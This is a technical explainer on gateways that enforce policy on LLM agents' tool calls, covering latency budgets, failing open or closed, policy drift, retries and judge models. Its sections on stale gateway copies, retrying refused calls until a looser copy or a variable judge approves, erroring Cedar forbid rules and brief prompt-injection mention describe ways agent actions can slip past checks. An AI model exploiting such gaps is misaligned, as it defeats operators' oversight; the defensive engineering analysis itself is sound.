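# How policy enforcement for LLM agents fails: latency, policy drift, and failing open or closed

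## How a gateway enforces policy on an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls over many steps. A tool call is a request for another system to do something, such as read a record, issue a refund or send an email. Many organisations send these calls through a gateway, a component outside the agent that allows or refuses each call. The gateway applies a policy, a set of rules for who may do what and under which conditions. People write and store the policy in a separate service, the control plane, which sends copies to the gateways.

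Products of this kind are recent. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its own in March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. Google has a product called Agent Gateway, and the open-source agentgateway does a similar job. Zhao, Pang and Zhang (2026), of the telecoms company China Unicom, have proposed a standard to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Their Internet-Draft, *Agent Gateway Policy Control Model*, is a work in progress that expires in January 2027. It defines an agent gateway broadly, as something that admits, routes, observes or rejects the interactions between agents and the tools, models and services they use.

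In this invented example, an online shop runs a refund agent that reads orders, issues refunds and emails customers. Each task takes 40 tool calls at six a minute, or just under seven minutes. Ten identical copies of the gateway share the traffic, and each polls the control plane for policy changes every 60 seconds. The policy lets the agent refund up to 500 dollars at a time. One afternoon the shop cuts that limit to 100 dollars.

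### Why the rules sit outside the agent

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues against replacing the gateway with a limit written into the agent's instructions. Nobody can predict a language model's output with certainty, and language models do not reliably separate commands from data. A customer can therefore redirect the shop's agent by planting an instruction in a complaint, an attack called prompt injection. A 100-dollar limit in the agent's instructions is only more text in the same input as the attack. But the model cannot access the refund system directly. Ordinary software has to turn its output into a call, and AWS puts the check there, treating the model as an untrusted actor.

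Developers can also limit an agent without a gateway. A fixed workflow removes the uncertainty, but also most of the reason for using a model. Requiring human approval for every action gives up the agent's autonomy, and people tire of approving requests all day. Checks inside each tool's code resist manipulation much better. AWS objects to them mainly because they are hard to maintain, since the rules end up scattered across many tools, where nobody can audit them together. That objection grows with the number of tools. A shop with three tools could reasonably put the limit in the refund tool itself, which would stop a 450-dollar refund just as well as a gateway would.

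Zhao and colleagues reach the same design by considering what a gateway's operator can control. The company that runs a gateway often cannot edit the prompts of the agents that use it or change how they plan, but it can decide what the gateway lets through.

A gateway can check only the calls routed through it, and it has limited information about those. In AWS's design, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but values such as an order quantity come from the model. A rule can limit these values without establishing that they are true, so a 90-dollar refund for a made-up complaint would pass the shop's new limit. More specific rules reduce this risk. *Governing AI agents at the gateway with Cerbos and agentgateway* (Olivier, 2026), a post on the site of the policy-engine vendor Cerbos, describes a rule that refuses any refund whose ticket number differs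 from that of the ticket the agent is working on.

### The path of a tool call

AWS's *Policy Overview* traces a call that could come from the shop. The agent asks to run the refund tool on order 12345 for 450 dollars. The request arrives with a token, a credential that identifies the user or service behind it. From the token and the request the gateway builds a query with four parts:

- the principal, or who is asking, which comes from the token
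- the action, which comes from the name of the tool
- the resource, which here is the gateway itself
- the context, which holds the tool's arguments, including the amount

The query goes to the decision service, which compares the call with the policy and returns allow or deny. AWS's sample rule permits a user named "refund-agent" to process refunds below $500, so the service allows this call. The gateway forwards the call to the refund tool, and the result goes back to the agent.

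When the gateway denies a call, the tool never receives it, but the agent still needs a reply. In Olivier's demonstration, an agent requests a $9,000 refund. The gateway returns a refusal with a reason, and the agent updates the ticket to tell the customer that the case needs escalation. If the gateway had returned only an error, the model would have had to guess what went wrong.

The decision service can run inside the gateway or across a network, and many of the possible failures depend on where it runs. In AgentCore, the operator attaches a policy engine to the gateway, and the engine evaluates every tool call. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* explains that Google's gateway makes a live network call to a separate authorization service, and that it can do so in two rounds. The first round checks only the request's headers, for instance to verify the agent's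 identity, and a request that fails is rejected without a second round. The second round examines the full content. It can screen for unsafe material or apply rules written in ordinary language, such as "do not refund a customer who has already received a replacement". A language model that decides whether an action breaks such a rule is called a judge model.

In the setup that Olivier describes, the open-source agentgateway also relies on an outside service. It carries the traffic and queries the Cerbos engine on every model request and tool call. Other gateways support the same query interface, so an operator can replace the gateway and keep the rules.

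A gateway's timeout is the longest it waits for a decision before treating the check as failed. Google Cloud's sample configurations set it to one second. The refund agent needs 40 decisions per task, or 80 if every call goes through both of Google's rounds.

### The path of a policy change

The new refund limit reaches the gateway by a different route. Someone in the finance team edits the rule. The control plane checks it, stores it as a new version and publishes it. Each gateway copy downloads that version at its next poll, validates it and replaces the old one with it. A gateway's policy snapshot is the policy it holds at a given moment, and it has a version and ideally an expiry time.

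Rules can be checked thoroughly before publication. AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. When a language model has drafted the rules from plain English, AWS describes two stages of verification. The first confirms that the rules refer to tools and parameters that exist. The second converts the rules into mathematical formulas and looks for ones that permit everything or can never apply. Cedar's analysis software can also compare an old policy with a new one and report whether the change permits more. If someone in finance meant to lower the shop's limit to 100 but typed 1,000, the comparison would show that the new policy was looser. An operator can also start AgentCore's engine in log-only mode, which records each decision without enforcing it.

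Since the ten gateway copies poll separately, each starts applying a policy change at its own time. The staleness window is the time between when a change is published and when a given gateway applies it. In the shop, it can last about a minute even when everything works. During that minute, one copy can allow a 300-dollar refund while another blocks it. Policy drift is any difference between the published policy and the policy a gateway applies.

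For this reason, Zhao and colleagues propose keeping separate records of what the operator configured and what the gateway has applied. The gateway must report each policy as pending, active, partially active, stale, failed or withdrawn. The shop's new limit would count as partially active until the tenth copy had it. "Stale" means only that the gateway's information about which connection belongs to which agent is out of date. The proposal recommends, but does not require, reporting the version number and activation time, which would expose an old policy most directly.

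The policy can also change during a task. The agent might look up an order while the refund limit is 500 dollars and request the refund two minutes later, when the limit is 100. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes the same dilemma for a file whose owner withdraws access while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the contents are sensitive, and cutting the user off may cause severe disruption.

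### Why the two paths are separate

The usual reference for this design is Special Publication 800-207 from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It covers zero trust, an approach to security in which no request is trusted just because of where it comes from. NIST divides access control between a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point. The decision point contains a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by instructing the enforcement point. The enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection to the protected system. In the shop, the gateway acts as the enforcement point and the decision service acts as the policy engine.

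NIST also separates traffic into a control plane, which carries the messages that configure the system and settle access, and a data plane, which carries the organisation's work. Enforcement points connect to both. NIST counts the access decision as control-plane activity, whereas AWS and Cerbos now use "control plane" for the place where people manage policies. In their products, a decision is part of the path of every tool call. NIST's model can also approve a session once and let data flow under that approval, while an agent gateway decides again at each call, so it depends more on fast decisions.

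Security is one reason for the separation. In NIST's design, ordinary systems cannot reach the control components directly, so an attacker who takes over the refund agent can attempt any tool call but cannot edit the limit. Another reason is that the finance team can change the limit without touching the agent's code. The separation also lets a gateway with its own snapshot and decision service keep working while the control plane is down. It uses the last accepted policy, which is the most recent snapshot it received and validated. In a cold start, a gateway copy starts with no stored snapshot, so it has no policy to fall back on.

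NIST warns that these components become "key components in any business process", and that work suffers when an enforcement point is slow or cannot reach the decision point. The local copy of the policy can also go out of date. Saltzer and Schroeder held that a system must check every access to every object. They advised scepticism towards any plan to gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because remembered results must be updated whenever authority changes. A policy snapshot stores rules rather than results, but it must be updated for the same reason.

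### Failing open and failing closed

Suppose the decision service doesn't answer on the 450-dollar refund before the timeout. A gateway that fails open lets an action through when the check on it can't be completed, so the money goes out unchecked. A gateway that fails closed refuses the action, and the customer waits. In many products, a single line of configuration sets this behavior. Google Cloud's samples set "failOpen" to false, and the agentgateway setup in Olivier's post sets "failureMode" to deny.

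Zhao and colleagues write that gateways "SHOULD" support failing closed for access-control policies when the information linking an agent to its connection is missing or stale. In IETF documents, "SHOULD" allows exceptions, and a gateway that follows this recommendation only has to offer failing closed as an option. Zhao and colleagues accept best-effort behaviour for policies that ration resources such as bandwidth.

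Failing closed is easy to confuse with the older principle of fail-safe defaults, which is to forbid whatever no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among their eight design principles and credited it to E. Glaser in 1965. They argued that a mistake in a system that works by granting permission tends to block someone, who complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, and in normal use nobody may notice. Suppose the shop adds a gift-card tool and forgets to write a rule for it. If the default is to deny, the first gift card fails and somebody asks why, but if the default is to permit, the agent can hand out gift cards for months.

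This principle determines how the decision service answers when it completes an evaluation and no rule permits the call, but not what the gateway does without a complete evaluation. The shop could write a strict policy that denies everything except three named actions, but if it set the gateway to fail open, every call would pass during an outage because the policy would not be checked.

The gap can also open inside a single evaluation, as it can in Cedar. According to its documentation, Cedar denies a request if any "forbid" rule applies. Otherwise, it allows the request if any "permit" rule applies and denies it if none does. Denying by default follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. But when a rule produces an error, for example because it refers to a missing customer attribute, Cedar skips the rule and decides as if it did not exist.

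The effect on the shop depends on how the refund limit is written. Suppose a single rule permits refunds of up to 100 dollars. If that rule produces an error, nothing permits the refund, so Cedar denies it. Now suppose one rule permits all refunds and a second forbids those above 100 dollars. If the second rule produces an error, Cedar skips it, the first still applies, and a 450-dollar refund goes through. Saltzer and Schroeder's contrast between permission and exclusion therefore applies even within a system that denies by default.

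Cedar's designers considered denying every request whenever any policy produced an error. They rejected this because an application running well on 100 policies could start refusing everything if the 101st had a fault. Cedar reports errors alongside its decision, so the calling software can still refuse the request. Checking policies beforehand against the list of real tools and parameters, as AgentCore does, prevents many of these errors. Protection against the rest depends on whether the calling software checks the reported errors.

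Enforcement can fail on the two paths in three ways. The decision service can answer too slowly, for example by taking three seconds when the gateway waits for one. A gateway copy can apply an old policy, as when the seventh copy has missed its last few polls and still allows refunds of 500 dollars. Or there can be no answer at all, because the decision service has crashed or because a new gateway copy has started with no snapshot while the control plane is unreachable.

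## Setting a time budget for policy checks

Every tool call waits for its check, so slow checks lengthen the task. The refund agent makes 40 calls in a 400-second task, one every ten seconds. One-millisecond checks would add only 40 milliseconds in total, but two-second checks would add 80 seconds. The gateway also needs a timeout, and choosing one requires knowing where the delay comes from, how much it varies and how many checks a task needs.

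### Where the time goes

The decision service takes time to evaluate the policy. A check takes longer if the request and response have to cross a network, if it has to wait behind other checks, or if the checking program has to be started first.

Start-up time is the easiest of these to overlook. cdot65's *Design Decisions* documents a set of hooks, small programs that the Cursor code editor runs on every prompt and response to send the text to Prisma AIRS, a security scanner from Palo Alto Networks. Each hook starts as a fresh process. It originally spent about 300 ms finding the program that runs it, 1,200 ms translating its source code and 200 ms loading modules before it called the scanner, which took about 600 ms more. Translating the code once, in advance, cut the total from about 2,300 ms to about 800 ms. These are a developer's rounded figures, but they put nearly three quarters of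 the original delay in start-up. With the one-second timeout in Google Cloud's samples, the original version would time out on every call, while the faster one would finish with about 200 ms left.

Distance sets a minimum network delay for each check. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the round trip to a decision service 1,500 kilometres away adds at least 15 ms, however fast the service evaluates the policy.

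A time budget based only on the monitor's measurements can miss most of the time an agent spends waiting for a check. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, timed the same checks at the monitor and in the agent's code. Their monitor, FORGE, keeps a graph of the messages and tool results that could have influenced each action, and tests the action against rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying data. They ran it on eight airline tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with up to 32 agents at once. At 32 agents, the median check took 0.19 ms at the monitor, including evaluation, queueing and the wait for the graph to update. The median measured in the agent's code was 0.72 ms. The difference came from transport, the code that intercepts the call, and Python threads competing for a lock that only one can hold.

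### Rules beside the gateway

Published times for evaluating rules close to the agent are all around a millisecond or less. FORGE's are the most informative because they were measured while agents were working. In a separate test, Palumbo and colleagues replayed 998 recorded checks repeatedly, and the monitor sustained about 24,000 decisions a second, enough for 240,000 simultaneous refund tasks. Real capacity would be lower because the replay used a fixed graph and left out the work of updating it.

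*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) reports a mean latency of 0.198 ms for a proxy that checks agents' actions on a developer's own computer. The benchmark had only 14 tests, all on macOS. The 95th percentile and the maximum are both 0.745 ms, so the percentile adds no information. Even if 19% of calls took longer than 0.745 ms, a run of 14 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The mean suggests that simple rules take little time to evaluate, but it doesn't help in choosing a timeout.

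In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report the lowest figure, an average of 3 microseconds per decision over 1,801 replayed tool calls. They used a language model to translate a written policy into rules before deployment, then checked tool calls against those rules without a model. The time covers only rule evaluation inside one Python process, with no network or queue.

Blocking an action can add far more time than checking it. The mean airline run in τ²-bench rose from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds with FORGE switched on. The recorded sessions contained about eight checks each, which take roughly 6 ms in total at 0.72 ms per check, too little to explain the extra 3.6 seconds. Some of the increase may be chance, since retail runs got slightly faster, but Palumbo and colleagues also point to the extra model calls an agent makes after a refusal. In a drug-safety system, agents kept trying to query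 a database before getting approval. Their mean run grew from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds as they were refused, asked for approval and tried again. A rule that wrongly refuses the shop's agent therefore adds at least one more model turn, which usually takes seconds.

### Judge models

Yu and colleagues also tested an alternative to compiled rules by rebuilding PolicyGuard, in which a language model reads the whole dialogue before every call that would change something. Over 250 simulated airline conversations, this verifier made 347 model calls. Conversations took an average of 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 with the compiled rules and 20.1 with no gate. If the verifier caused all the extra time over the compiled rules, each verdict took about 11 seconds on average. That estimate is rough because the agent may also have taken more turns after the verifier refused a call than after the rules did.

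The slower verifier did not clearly help the agent complete more tasks. The agent succeeded in 47.2% of attempts with the verifier and 47.6% with the rules, although 50 benchmark tasks could be too few to detect a moderate difference. When Yu and colleagues used a model running on their own hardware as the verifier, it did significantly worse than the rules.

Compiled rules take extra work before deployment because they have to be checked for errors. When Yu and colleagues switched off their compiler's checks on its own output, 8 of the 14 airline rules it produced could never work. In a retail test, the rule "authenticate the user before any action" blocked the tools that authenticate users. Compiled rules also miss violations that their terms can't describe. In 8 of 288 simulated attacks on a banking agent, the rules allowed a payment the attacker had requested, because they counted any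 payment to someone the customer had paid before as one the customer had requested. A model that reads the conversation could detect that the customer hadn't asked for the payment.

Google offers a check of this kind, described by Pogorelec (2026) in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*. In November 2026 the feature was in Preview, Google's label for a product before general release. A judge model tests each proposed tool call against the user's request and against rules in plain English, and the call has to pass both tests. In an example from Google Cloud's *Overview* of the feature, a rule bars automated refunds above $75, so the judge rejects a refund for an $89 order.

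Unlike the checks described so far, the judge checks the model's response before the agent receives it. The gateway intercepts the response and sends the judge the proposed call, the rules and the chat history. If the judge rejects the call, the gateway replaces it with a denial message. The judge can't handle streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, so the agent has to wait for the model's complete response and then for the judge's decision.

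Neither the overview nor Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* gives a typical delay. An operator can measure each request's delay by turning on tracing, and can collect figures in "dry run", Google's name for log-only mode. In a sample log entry for a refund check, the judge processed 1,816 input tokens and generated 43. Models process input much faster than they generate output, so a verdict this short should take less time than an ordinary answer. But the input includes the chat history, so the judge will have more text to process on the refund agent's fortieth call than on its first.

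Multiplying the measured delays by the refund agent's 40 calls gives rough, illustrative totals:

| Kind of check | Delay per check | Added to a 400-second task |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled rules (Yu and colleagues) | 0.003 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Local proxy (Aravind) | 0.198 ms | 8 ms |
| FORGE, timed at the agent (Palumbo and colleagues) | 0.72 ms | 29 ms |
| Remote scanner, code translated in advance (cdot65) | about 800 ms | 32 seconds |
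| Model verifier (estimated from Yu and colleagues) | about 11 seconds | more than 7 minutes |

Few of those 40 calls need a judge. Looking up an order moves no money, and a rule can check a 100-dollar limit in microseconds and get it right every time. A judge is worth its delay when a condition depends on a fact that appears only in the conversation, such as whether the customer has already received a replacement. If the shop used a judge only for the refund and the email at the end of the task, at 11 seconds each, it would add about 22 seconds. Google lets an operator attach a rule to a single tool, but its test against the user's request covers every proposed call unless the operator switches it off entirely.

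### How small failure rates add up

A timeout that seems generous for one check may be too short for a whole task. Suppose 0.1% of checks exceed it. The chance that all 40 checks in a task finish in time is 0.999^40, so the chance that at least one is late is

1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 3.9%.

If each call must pass three checks in series, such as an identity check, a content scan and a rule, the task contains 120 checks, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.999^120, or about 11.3%. Three checks per call is realistic, since Google Cloud allows up to four authorization policies on a gateway for outgoing calls and evaluates them one after another.

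This arithmetic assumes that late checks occur independently. In practice they tend to cluster, because a busy minute or a restarting server slows many checks at once. Over 1,000 tasks, the 0.1% rate produces about 40 late checks. If they were independent, they would affect about 39 tasks. If they all fell within the same minute, they would affect fewer tasks, some of them several times. An operator can't distinguish these cases from the average rate alone, so it helps to count affected tasks as well as late checks.

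### Delay near full load

Queueing causes much of this clustering, and it grows suddenly. The simplest model of a queue gives the mean time from a check's arrival to its answer as

1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

The model assumes that a single server handles checks one at a time in order of arrival, that checks arrive randomly and independently, and that evaluation times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. It also assumes that the queue can grow without limit and that checks arrive more slowly, on average, than the server can handle them.

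Suppose the shop's ten gateway copies all query one remote decision service, which takes 10 ms per check on average and so can handle 100 checks a second. In the model, the share of checks that take longer than a second is e^(−(service rate − arrival rate)). The last column treats the 40 checks in a task as independent. All the figures are illustrative.

| Checks arriving per second | Mean delay | Checks over 1 second | Tasks with at least one |
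|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | almost none | almost none |
| 80 | 50 ms | almost none | almost none |
| 90 | 100 ms | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| 95 | 200 ms | 0.7% | 24% |
| 99 | 1,000 ms | 37% | nearly all |

Each running task sends a check every ten seconds, so 900 simultaneous tasks produce 90 checks a second and put the service at 90% load. Adding 50 tasks raises the load to 95%. This doubles the mean delay, which few people would notice, but it also makes checks about 150 times as likely to take more than one second. As a result, a service that looked healthy at 90% load can now disrupt a quarter of all tasks.

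Real services can be faster or slower than the model predicts. If every evaluation took exactly 10 ms, the time spent waiting in the queue would halve. Several servers sharing one queue also stay fast until closer to full load. Bursts increase delay, for instance when many agents start work on the hour. The formula doesn't directly fit a judge model, which processes many requests together, but a judge model also slows down as its load rises. In all these cases, delay climbs steeply near full capacity, so the shop should add capacity well before that point.

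### When a retry helps

A retry works when the first failure had a temporary cause, such as a dropped connection or a pause in one copy of the decision service. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, a check and its retry both fail once in a million times, and the share of 40-call tasks that meet a failure drops from 3.9% to 0.004%. Retrying is also safe because checking whether a refund is allowed moves no money, whereas repeating the refund itself could pay the customer twice.

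Retries can make overload worse, because each one adds to the load that caused the failure. Suppose the illustrative service receives 95 checks a second and the gateway retries every timed-out check once. The retries raise the arrival rate to about 95.6, and 1.3% of checks then time out instead of 0.7%. This causes more retries, which raise the rate to 96.2, then 97.2, and then above 100, where the queue grows without limit. The example assumes that the service keeps processing checks the gateway has abandoned, as many services do. In this model, the runaway growth starts at about 94 checks a second, so the same retry rule would do no harm at 90.

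Retries also multiply when several components make them. If the gateway tries each check twice and the agent tries each failed call three times, one refund can produce six checks. Agents are prone to retrying because the error they normally receive gives them no reason not to. A gateway set to fail closed normally returns a generic server error when a check fails or times out, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource* reference for the setting.

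One common precaution is exponential backoff, in which each retry waits longer than the one before. The software library behind cdot65's hooks does this. Backoff spreads retries out but doesn't limit their number, so a system can also cap them, for example at 1% of all checks. The cap rarely matters on a normal day, but in an overload it stops retries from adding load that causes more retries.

A retry is justified only when the policy check returns no answer. Asking again after a denial is pointless if the check is a rule, because a rule gives the same answer to the same question every time. It is dangerous if the check is a judge model. Pogorelec quotes a Google engineer's warning that the judge's verdicts may vary, so an agent that repeats a refused call gets another chance to have it approved.

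### Caching decisions and checking in parallel

A gateway can skip a check by reusing the answer to an earlier one. If it did this for half of the refund agent's calls, the task would need 20 checks instead of 40, and the chance of at least one late check would fall from 3.9% to 2.0%. Reuse works best for reads, because the agent may look up the same order several times. Refund checks are poor candidates because the order and amount differ each time and a wrong answer costs money.

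Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered results applies to caching, which is one more source of policy drift. But even under a fixed policy, the right answer can differ between two identical calls, and a cache that stored the first "allow" would have wrongly allowed the later call in each of the following cases. FORGE may allow an email to an outside address at the start of a session and refuse the same email once the agent has read an untrusted document and a confidential file. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, a customer's confirmation covered one change, so a second identical change needed a new "yes". Aravind set a limit of 30 commands a minute, and AgentWall allowed the first 30 identical calls and refused the 31st.

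Caching things other than decisions carries less risk. The gateway can keep its connection to the decision service open, keep the checking program running and load the rules into memory once. These measures remove start-up time, and each check still produces a new decision.

Running several checks on the same call at once also saves time. Three checks of 600 ms each take 1.8 seconds in series but only a little over 600 ms in parallel, because the call waits only for the slowest. The chance of a timeout is still 11.3% for a 40-call task, since all three answers still have to arrive. Parallel checks also waste work. Google's two rounds start with the identity check, which takes less compute, and only calls that pass it go on to the content checks. If both ran at once, the content checks would also process the calls that fail the identity check, which would add to the load on the slowest service.

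The gateway could go further and start the tool call before the verdict arrives, holding back the result until the check passes. That can work for reading an order from the shop's own database, but not for issuing a refund or sending an email, which nobody can take back. Even a read can do damage if it goes to an outside service, because the query may contain private data.

### Choosing the timeout

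The shop can start by deciding what share of tasks a timeout may disturb. If it accepts 1%, each of the 40 checks may be late with a probability of at most 1 − 0.99^(1/40), which is about 0.025%, or one in 4,000. The timeout must therefore be at or above the 99.975th percentile of the measured delays. Monitoring tools commonly show the 99th percentile, but a timeout set there would disturb a third of all tasks. With three checks per call instead of one, the limit on late checks falls to about one in 12,000.

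Estimating such a percentile takes a lot of data, since only 25 of every 100,000 checks fall beyond it. The measurements should come from the gateway, for the reason FORGE's two medians show, and should include the busiest hour and the first checks after a restart. They also need a longer timeout than the one under consideration, because a check cut off after one second might have finished in 1.1 seconds or not at all. Log-only mode is well suited to collecting these measurements because a late verdict blocks nothing.

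The rest of the system limits how long policy checks can take. Google's gateway lets an operator set a timeout between 10 ms and 10 seconds. Google Cloud applies the timeout to each message exchanged with the checking service, and one check can involve several messages, so a call can wait longer than the configured time. Four checks in series with one-second timeouts could delay a call for four seconds or more. If the agent's software stops waiting after three seconds, the agent may send the refund again while the gateway is still checking the first request, and both could go through.

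A judge model needs its own, much longer timeout. One second is enough for a rule, but it would cut off most verdicts from a judge that took anything like the 11 seconds estimated from the tests by Yu and colleagues. Google's maximum of ten seconds would also be too short for a judge that slow. Google's sample configuration for connecting its judge sets no timeout, although the reference lists the field as required, so operators have to find a value from their own traces. These timeouts don't suit human approval, because a person may take an hour to reply. When AgentWall returns "ask" instead of allow or deny, the gateway should treat the call as pending, with its own expiry time, rather than as a slow check.

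If the measured percentile is higher than the shop can tolerate, a shorter timeout would only turn slow answers into missing ones. It is better to reduce the delay by keeping the checking program running, moving the decision service closer, adding capacity, or replacing a judge with a rule where a rule is enough.

A check that runs past the timeout counts as failed, whatever timeout the shop chooses. Suppose the timeout is one second and the decision service refuses the 450-dollar refund. If the refusal arrives in 0.9 seconds, the gateway blocks the payment. If it takes 1.1 seconds, the gateway has already timed out, so it sends the money if it fails open and blocks the payment if it fails closed.

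## Measuring and limiting policy drift

A fast check still gives the wrong answer if the gateway applies the wrong rules. Policy drift has several causes, and downloading the newest rules fixes only some of them.

### Where drift comes from

The simplest cause of drift is an old policy snapshot, like the one the seventh gateway copy had after it missed its polls. This kind of drift ends at the next successful poll.

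A snapshot can become wrong within hours if someone withdraws a permission. In *Everything is Under Control*, the developer mgbec describes a test system on AgentCore whose sign-in service issues tokens that list the user's groups, which the Cedar rules then read. Suppose the shop did the same and removed the refund agent from the group that may issue refunds. A token issued ten minutes earlier would still list the group, so the gateway would keep allowing refunds until the token expired. A newer snapshot wouldn't help, because the rule is the same and the outdated group list is in the token.

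Rules also stop matching when the things they name change. The sample refund rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* names its gateway by a unique identifier, and AWS's *Schema constraints* requires this of any rule about a specific tool. When mgbec's deployment software replaced its gateway, the new one had a different identifier, so the old rules no longer matched it. Calls that had worked before failed because no rule permitted them. The fix was to delete the rules and recreate them with the new identifier.

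The same change could also let calls through if the shop had written its limit as a broad permission plus a prohibition. A permission that covers all tools can match any gateway by type, so it would still apply on the new gateway, but the prohibition would not because it names only the old one.

Tools change as well. When someone creates or edits a policy, AgentCore checks that its rules refer to real tools, according to AWS's *Policy create and update*. But the team that owns a tool can rename it later, and some other changes would pass the check even if it ran again. If a refund tool switched from cents to dollars, for example, a limit of 10,000 would still be a valid whole number, but it would allow refunds of up to $10,000 instead of $100.

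A check can disappear even if the rules don't change. AgentCore's command for updating a gateway replaces the whole configuration, erasing any field the command leaves out. This happened to mgbec several times, removing the programs that limited request rates and hid personal data.

An organisation may also publish policy in several places when only one takes effect. Anthropic documents this for its coding agent, Claude Code, which can receive company-wide settings from a server, device-management software or a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain. For example, if the file lists the internet domains that the agent's sandbox may contact and another team sets an unrelated option on the server, the list stops applying unless a separate setting locks it. Claude Code shows no warning,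 although its status command names the sources it skipped. Administrators can choose to merge the sources instead, but merging also brings in permissions from the lower-ranked sources, so it is safe only if administrators control all of them.

Gateway copies can disagree even when each is less than a minute behind the current policy. Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate how long the disagreement lasts and how many calls it affects.

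### How long an old rule stays in force

The staleness window of a gateway copy has three parts:

staleness window = publishing delay + wait for the next poll + loading time.

The publishing delay is the time the control plane takes to check a change and make it available. It is easy to overlook because the command that submits a change may return before the change is available. According to AWS's *UpdatePolicy* reference, the operation runs in the background, and the caller has to request its status to learn when it has finished. Loading time covers downloading the snapshot, validating it and replacing the old one.

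The wait for the next poll is usually the longest part. If a change is equally likely at any moment, the wait averages half the polling interval. With hourly polling, which Anthropic uses for Claude Code's server settings, the refund agent would follow the old rules for 30 minutes on average and an hour at most. At six calls a minute, that is 180 calls on average and 360 at most.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source decision service that can run beside a gateway. According to its *Configuration* reference, OPA waits 60 to 120 seconds between downloads by default. The average in the table assumes that every delay in that range is equally likely.

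| Time between polls | Average wait | Calls under old rules, average | Calls under old rules, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 180 | 360 |
| 60 to 120 seconds | 47 seconds | 4.7 | 12 |
| 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 | 6 |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 1 |

These counts are for a single running task. With 900 tasks running at once, the shop makes 90 calls a second, so an average wait of 30 seconds covers 2,700 calls. If each 40-call task includes one refund, about 68 of those calls are refunds, and the ones between 100 and 500 dollars break the new limit. Hourly polling would raise the total number of refunds during the average wait from 68 to about 4,050.

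Polling more often helps until publishing and loading make up most of the window. Suppose publishing takes five seconds and loading takes one. The average window is then 36 seconds with a 60-second polling interval, 11 seconds with a 10-second interval and 6.5 seconds with a one-second interval. Going from a 10-second interval to a one-second interval multiplies polling traffic by ten and shortens the average window by 4.5 seconds.

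With ten copies, the shop also has to wait for the slowest. If they poll independently, the chance that one copy has polled within t seconds of the change is t/60, and the chance that all ten have is (t/60)^10. The average time until the last one polls is therefore

60 × 10/11 ≈ 55 seconds.

By the same reasoning, the first copy polls after 60/11 seconds, or about 5, so the copies disagree for about 49 seconds. Adding copies delays the moment when the new limit applies everywhere, but it doesn't put more calls under the old rules, because each copy still waits 30 seconds on average.

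All of this assumes that every poll succeeds. One failed poll adds another 60 seconds, and a copy that has stopped polling keeps the old rule indefinitely.

### Polling, pushing and asking on every call

Polling is slow but robust, because the control plane needs no list of gateways and a successful poll makes up for earlier ones that failed. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* page describes a variant, long polling, that removes most of the wait. OPA sends a request, and the server holds it open until a change arrives or a time limit passes, then OPA sends another. If the server doesn't support long polling, OPA goes back to ordinary polling, which could take two minutes to deliver an update. Operators who rely on updates arriving within a second should therefore measure the delay.

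With pushing, the control plane sends each change as soon as it has it. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres et al., 2019) describes Google's permission system, which stores more than two trillion permissions for products such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The system pushes changes to programs that keep their own index of its data. When a push connection goes quiet, there may be no changes or the connection may have failed. Zanzibar's stream therefore includes heartbeats, markers that show how far the receiver has got. After a break, the receiver sends back the last marker and resumes from there. A gateway that relies on pushes also benefits from an occasional poll, which would catch a change that the stream had lost.

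A gateway could instead store no rules and ask a central service about every call. That removes the wait for the next poll, but each of the refund agent's 40 calls then needs a network trip and fails if the service is unreachable. A large central service can drift too, because its many servers keep their own copies of the data. Pang and colleagues considered checking every request against the latest permissions, but decided against it because servers around the world would have to synchronise first, which is slow and fails more often.

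They let most checks use slightly old data from a nearby copy. Over a sample week, the median time for these checks peaked at about 3 ms and the 99th percentile at about 20 ms. Checks that needed data from the last ten seconds often had to contact another region, but they were about a hundredth as common. The shop could similarly check refunds with a central service and order lookups against a local snapshot.

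### Why mixed versions and retries are dangerous together

A rule gives the same answer to the same question every time only while every gateway copy has the same version of it. Suppose nine copies apply the 100-dollar limit, the seventh still applies the 500-dollar limit, and a load balancer sends each call to a copy at random. The agent asks for a 300-dollar refund and gets a refusal. If it keeps trying, the chance that at least one of five attempts reaches the seventh copy is

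1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

If 90% of gateways are up to date and each attempt goes to a random gateway, an agent that tries an action ten times has a 65% chance of reaching at least one outdated gateway. Ordinary retry code can cause this without any bad intent from the agent. A dashboard that shows 90% of gateways up to date therefore understates the risk for any action an agent may retry.

Sending all the calls in a task to the same copy reduces the chance to 10%, because the same rule then applies when a request is repeated. But every task assigned to the seventh copy runs entirely under the old limit.

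Zanzibar avoids this kind of disagreement about its own configuration. Its servers load configuration changes independently, so at any moment they hold different ranges of versions. A monitoring job finds the range that all of them have. The first server to receive a request picks one point in that range, and every server that helps with the request uses it.

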